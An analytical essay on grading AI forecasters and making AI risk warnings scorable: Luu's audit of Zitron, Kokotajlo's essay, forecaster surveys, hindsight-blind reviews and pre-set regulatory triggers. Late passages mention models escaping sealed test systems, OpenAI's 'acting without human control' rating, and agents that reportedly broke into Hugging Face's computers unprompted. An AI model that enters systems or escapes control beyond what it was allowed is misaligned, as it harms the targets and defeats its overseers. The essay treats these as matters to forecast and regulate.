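
### Grading the forecasters

Most people who argue about AI have never given a probability, so checking their record means interpreting what they wrote. The programmer Dan Luu did this for Ed Zitron, a widely cited critic of the AI industry, in *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*. Luu asked ChatGPT for a list of Zitron's predictions, without asking for good or bad ones, read or skimmed the posts it linked to, and dropped predictions that were untestable or bound to come true. The rest were generally wrong. In November 2024, for example, Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company", but its revenue grew by 22% the next year. He also said that Google's boss should be fired for forecasting that its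 Gemini chatbot would have 500 million users by the end of the year, but Gemini reached 750 million.

Luu was fairer to Zitron than an earlier critic on Reddit, who had listed a failed prediction that OpenAI would collapse within two years. Zitron had actually written that OpenAI would either collapse or raise a lot more money, and it raised the money. Luu left this prediction out because it was nearly certain to be true of any company that loses money. Including such predictions can make a bad record look good. Someone who makes ten forecasts at 90% confidence and gets them all wrong has a very poor Brier score of 0.81. Adding 990 correct forecasts at 99.99% lowers it to 0.008. The best protection is to compare people only on questions that all of them answered.

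Luu also noticed that Zitron made fewer dated predictions after writing that attaching things to a time "isn't super useful". Anyone graded only on dated claims, including people who warn of catastrophe, can improve their record by no longer making them.

The audit has weaknesses, most of which Luu admits. Luu wrote it after four hours' sleep, expects it to contain several errors, and had to correct one prediction that probably referred to GPT-4.5 instead of GPT-5. Luu also judged Zitron's confidence from his tone, rating some claims at 99.9999% or more, a figure Zitron never gave. Luu thinks a team of people grading independently would do better. The case of Ray Kurzweil, an inventor known for predicting rapid technological progress, shows why this is needed. His admirers say 86% of his predictions came true. Luu's earlier audit, *Futurist predictions*, put the figure at 7%, and Luu says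 both figures refer to the same predictions.

Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 essay "What 2026 Looks Like", on which Rutger Bregman relies, has done much better. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) extracts 35 predictions for 2022 to 2024 and grades 19 as right, 9 as partly right or ambiguous, and 7 as wrong. The share graded right fell from 7 of 9 for 2022 to 7 of 16 for 2024, as expected for forecasts further ahead.

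This is impressive for an essay written before ChatGPT, but the grading was rough. One person did it in about an hour, mostly by intuition, and then changed several scores after consulting Eli Lifland, who later co-wrote *AI 2027* with Kokotajlo. Some of the predictions were vague, such as "the hype is building". Kokotajlo had also presented the essay as one plausible story and given no probabilities, so one can't calculate a Brier score or tell whether he was about as accurate as he expected to be.

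### Choosing winners afterwards

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* presents Kokotajlo as the forecaster who "got it all right", before listing some things he got wrong. Few people would have heard of his 2021 essay if it had failed. If 1,000 people each guess ten coin tosses, about one will get all ten right, and that person is no more likely than anyone else to guess the next ten. Kokotajlo's essay was too detailed for luck alone to be a good explanation, and he could give reasons for each step. But in Clara Collier's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (2026), he says he "kind of got lucky" with the exact years. People who discover a forecaster through such a success should expect the next forecasts to be somewhat worse.

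It is safer to choose the forecasters first and then follow all of them. The Forecasting Research Institute did this in 2022 with 169 people, some of them experts on particular dangers and others "superforecasters", who had excellent records on earlier questions. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* analyzes the first 38 questions with known answers. Both groups badly underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters gave AI only a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%. Both groups also overestimated progress in green technology. Overall, they were about equally accurate.

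The institute had hoped that accuracy on short-term questions would show whose estimates of the risk of human extinction to trust, but it found no correlation between forecasters' short-term accuracy and their extinction estimates. Individual forecasters were also no more accurate than a simple rule that nothing would change, partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events that did not happen. Someone who says 0% has the same advantage over a short period.

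### Predicting capability and predicting harm

Kokotajlo's clearest mistake was about a harm. He expected AI propaganda to flood the internet by 2024, and rival political groups to end up with separate AI systems and separate versions of the web. He told Collier that he had "basically missed this", though he was unsure how much hidden propaganda there might be. *Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far* found that his technical predictions were generally more accurate than his predictions about society.

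There is a similar pattern in a survey of 421 people who made forecasts for 2025, most of them worried about AI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that their median forecast was close to the result on most tests of AI ability. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, it was 40% and the best model scored 40.7%. They did less well on whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were:

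| Area | Median forecast that the rating would rise | Result | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 60% | Rose | 0.16 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 30% | Rose | 0.49 |
| Acting without human control | 65% | Rose | 0.12 |
| Persuasion | 40% | OpenAI dropped the category | None |

The average for the first three is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by saying 50% every time. Three linked questions are far too few to judge anyone by. In this case, the worried forecasters were not worried enough about weapons, although a danger rating does not mean that harm has occurred.

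Forecasts of actual disasters are rarer. *2025 in AI predictions* includes a forecast that an AI incident would cause billions of dollars of damage or kill hundreds of people in 2025, and grades it "likely false".

A likely reason for the difference is that forecasters of capability can extend a trend from several years of test scores. Harm also depends on criminals, voters, companies and police, and the worst harms have no past cases to count. When Collier asked how much the 2021 essay should make people believe *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo replied, "Certainly not zero, but not infinite either." That seems fair for the forecasts about technology in *AI 2027*, but less fair for its forecasts about harm.

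### A review that hides the outcome

We can learn little from scores about a single catastrophe, so it may be better to grade the decision. A review panel could judge a decision from 2023 or 2024, such as the veto of SB 1047, by the evidence available when it was made. But it is hard to find reviewers who don't know what happened next. Asking them to ignore it is not enough, as the Duluth bridge experiment with jurors showed.

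Organisers could disguise the case by changing the names and the technology, and mix it with real decisions about chemicals or medicines, some of which ended in disaster. They could also tell half the reviewers what actually happened. The gap between the two groups' ratings would show how much hindsight affected their judgment. Someone who knows the outcome still has to assemble the documents, and may pick those that now look important. To limit this, a supporter and an opponent of the decision could each choose half the documents, using nothing written after the day of the decision.

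An AI model trained only on text from before the decision could also serve as a reviewer, since it could not know the outcome. But early models were poor judges. *Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far* tested o3-mini, whose knowledge ends in October 2023, as a grader, and its grades differed from the human ones by an average of 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 2. A newer model might judge better if someone trained it only on old text.

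Decisions would be easier to review if decision makers wrote down their reasons and probabilities at the time. The swine flu advisers of 1976 revealed their odds only after they knew there had been no pandemic. Newsom's veto message gives reasons but no probabilities. One page would be enough to record the chance of serious harm with and without the rule, the cost of the rule, and the evidence that would change the governor's mind. Anyone could then use the cost-loss rule to check whether the decision followed from the figures.

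Some AI forecasters already write this way. For each of five fields, *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) gives AI about an 80% chance of managing an easier task by the end of the year and about a 20% chance of managing a harder one. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), an audit of a 2024 essay that predicted AGI by 2027, states in advance what evidence would reverse each of its verdicts.

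### Triggers fixed in advance

A government can also agree beforehand on what will make it tighten or relax a rule, so it doesn't have to argue afterwards about what each event means. One simple trigger is the threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations in California's SB 53. Developers can tell in advance whether they will cross it, but it depends only on the size of the training run, not on anything people learn about the model.

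OpenAI's safety framework of December 2023 tied its triggers to what models could do. For example, a model's rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons would rise to "high" if it could help anyone with basic training, such as an introductory university biology course, to create such a threat. This was one of the ratings that rose in 2025. The trigger is a good one because testers can look for the ability before anyone is hurt. But OpenAI removed its persuasion category in April 2025, before anyone could find out whether a model would reach "high" in it. A trigger is much less useful if the company it restricts can delete it, so an outside body should decide when a model has met a trigger and when to change the trigger.

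Triggers for relaxing a rule are just as important, because a regulator who fears blame has little reason to repeal anything. Anderljung and colleagues, for example, propose reconsidering restrictions on a model after about 12 months. Their proposal relies on close monitoring, because a year without incidents would show very little on its own.

### Rewriting a vague warning

*SAVE 2050* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026), a proposal for a worldwide forecasting system, would have people register each forecast with its date, place, probability, conditions, author and evidence. A warning needs the same details, plus some advice. An invented warning in the style of 2023 might read, "AI could soon slip out of our control, with catastrophic results. Governments must act now." The table shows how its author might have written it with these details in July 2023, using invented figures.

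| Part of the warning | Version that people could score |
|---|---|
| Systems | Models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic or Meta that beat GPT-4 on a named set of tests |
| Capability | A 30% chance that by the end of 2026 such a model breaks into an outside organisation's computers when nobody has told it to enter them |
| Harm without a rule | If no federal law requires outside safety tests by the end of 2025, a 4% chance that by the end of 2030 such a break-in kills more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage |
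| Harm with a rule | A 2% chance of the same harm if there is such a law |
| Advice | Pass the law if it would cost less than $1 billion, assuming that the harm would cost $50 billion on average |
| Trigger to tighten | Require licences if a model escapes from a sealed test system in more than one of 20 attempts |
| Trigger to relax | Drop the tests for models of a given ability if skilled testers fail for 12 months to make one escape |
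| Judges | One person chosen by the author, one by a critic, and a third chosen by those two |

The capability forecast could already be scored, because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The author would score 0.49 and a critic who had said 5% would score 0.90. The judges would only have to decide whether anybody had told the agents to enter those computers, not whether the agents had "gone rogue". This question is easy to think of now that the attack has happened, but an author in 2023 would have needed to write 20 such questions without knowing which would matter, and the critic would have had to answer all of them.

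The harm forecasts would remain open until 2030. Because the United States passed no federal law requiring outside tests by the end of 2025, only the 4% forecast could ever be scored, and a single result would barely test it. The advice depends on the difference between that forecast and the 2% forecast, which nobody could check. The author would have to defend the difference with other evidence, such as how many dangerous faults outside testers find that companies had missed.

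Thousands of signatories won't all believe the same probability, but a letter's organizers could ask each of them for a figure and publish the whole range. In the Forecasting Research Institute's study, the median forecast was considerably more accurate than the typical individual's. Publishing the range for the pause letter would also have shown readers that many signatories did not expect a catastrophe.
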